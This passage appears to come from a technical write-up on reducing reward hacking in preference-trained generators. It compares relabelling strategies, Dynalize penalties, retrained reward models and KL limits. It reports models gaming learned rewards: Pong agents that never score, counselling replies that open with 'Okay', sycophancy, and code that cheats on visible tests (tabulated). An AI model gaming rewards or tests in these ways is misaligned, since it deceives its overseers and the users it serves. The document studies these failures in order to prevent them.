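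Ties would help more in this calculation. If the evaluator instead marks 30 pairs that differ only in the cue as equally good, the cue's advantage goes to zero after very long training. With penalties on large weights or early stopping, the ties would remove only part of the advantage.

The researcher can't be sure which pairs conflict until the evaluator has labelled them. To find candidates, the researcher can fit a crude reward to the cue alone, such as average colour, and pick pairs that this reward and a control scorer rank differently. If 60% of these turn out to be conflict pairs, getting 30 conflict pairs takes 50 labels. These labels should not go into the held-out set, because the selected pairs don't represent the generator's ordinary outputs.

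### Letting disagreement choose the pairs

*Active querying* chooses pairs without anyone having to name a cue. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained several reward models on resampled versions of the same comparisons, then asked people about the pairs of video clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found no improvement from the same approach and went back to choosing pairs at random. They used up to 6,800 labels per game, mostly simulated.

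Later methods that estimate how much information each comparison would provide have done better, including those of Schacht and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. But scorers that have all learned the same confounded cue score alike on it, so a method that selects comparisons by disagreement has no basis for selecting ones that would test that cue. Active querying should therefore be better at finding chance cues than confounded ones.

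### Asking the evaluator which features matter

Evaluators can also say directly which features should count. If an evaluator says that brightness doesn't matter, the researcher can immediately set its weight to zero, provided the embedding has a direction that represents brightness and little else.

Such answers are more useful for ruling features out than for defining the target. People often can't list everything that makes a picture good, and they may be wrong about what sways them. An evaluator who says that brightness is irrelevant but picks the brighter of two otherwise identical pictures 35 times out of 40 has shown a bias toward brightness.

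### Labelling while the generator trains

Researchers can also spread the labels over the training run, so the evaluator keeps judging the generator's current output. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. For the robot tasks, people compared 700 pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, while the agent was training. When the researchers instead collected all the labels at the start, the agents sometimes learned strange behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, some avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips presumably contained little evidence that a long rally is worth less than a point.

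Hiranaka and colleagues take repeated labelling further with HERO, which updates its embedding with 64 new labels every round. Each round has very few labels, but the chance cues differ between rounds and partly cancel out. In the averaging model, the sum of eight updates, each from 64 labels, points as close to the target as one update from all 512. A confounded cue does not cancel, because it pushes in the same direction every round.

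Repeated labelling can also remove the variation an evaluator needs to correct a spurious cue. If all 64 images are green by the sixth round, the evaluator can't compare green images with any others in that batch. HERO may be prone to this because it starts new images from noise close to the noise that produced the images the evaluator liked. Mixing a few images from the untuned generator into every batch would keep that comparison possible.

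Tien and colleagues found in 50 rounds of simulated relabelling that new labels don't always fix the problem. Their results may differ from HERO's because of the tasks or how the reward models were trained. No study has compared early labelling with repeated labelling on a budget of a few hundred human labels.

### Retraining on known exploits

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a list of exploits is enough to repair a reward model. One of their tasks was to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward model had learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on psychologists' annotations. Language model judges rated the counselling in simulated conversations on a scale from 1 to 6. Over 200 training steps, the rating rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, while the learned reward kept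 rising. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

Their method, *Dynalize*, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model looks at 32 recent replies with their scores and can describe one undesirable habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model checks every later reply for the habits described so far, and each match lowers the reply's score by 0.5 points. With these penalties, the rating peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. Creative writing showed a similar improvement. In counselling, the method added penalties from step 5 to step 187, which is further evidence that a short trial can miss exploits.

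The researchers then used the habits they had found to build about 15,000 new pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply had none of the habits and a high score from the old reward model, and the rejected reply had at least one habit. Retraining on the old and new pairs hardly changed accuracy on the test set (78.5% before and 78.6% after). When they trained a new generator on this reward, the counselling rating again rose and then fell.

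Baldo and colleagues describe the retrained reward model's exploits as mostly different from the earlier ones. Some were clearly familiar, such as asking several questions at once and repeating the patient's words before a question. A new one was ending a conversation with a single word such as "Night." Many of the original exploits had made replies longer, so the retraining may have overcorrected.

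The experiment involved no human relabelling. The preferred replies had to score highly under the old reward model, so they could carry over any of its biases that were not on the list. The rejected replies always contained a listed habit, which risks creating a new shortcut, as happened with POVID. An evaluator who compared the same replies could have avoided both problems. The result is therefore good evidence against a single automatic repair, but weaker evidence against repeated relabelling by people.

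### Relabelling, penalties or a tighter KL limit

Beigi and colleagues compared similar remedies for training language models: a KL penalty, a reward model retrained on the exploits from their search, and a reward that shrinks whenever the auditor flags a likely exploit. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter model. "Gaming" is the share of programming answers that cheat on visible tests, and "Solved" is the share that pass hidden ones.

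| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Gaming | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No remedy | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor during training | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced exploitation the least and lowered helpfulness the most. Retraining did better, and adjusting the reward during training did best. The ranking on the measures of exploitation was the same for two other language models. But the table includes only one strength of KL penalty, and another might have balanced exploitation and helpfulness better. The retrained reward model was also repaired only once, while the auditor could respond to every answer.

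For a project with 300 labels, a KL limit is a sensible precaution from the start because it needs no labels and no knowledge of the cue. However, it slows useful changes as well as harmful ones, and Rafailov and colleagues' results suggest that a tight limit can make an easy cue a larger part of what the generator learns. Penalties require someone to describe the cue and a reliable way to detect it. They also come too late to stop an exploit from first appearing, and the generator may move to another cue, as in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with length.

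Relabelling uses scarce human judgments, but it is the only one of the three that adds information about the target. It can also correct a mistaken penalty, for instance if the evaluator likes green mountains after all. A practical plan is to fit the first reward to 200 labels and save the other 100 for outputs from trials. In the averaging model with 30 features, this lowers the first reward's cosine with the target from 0.85 to 0.79, a modest loss in exchange for labels on outputs that a random sample would rarely include.
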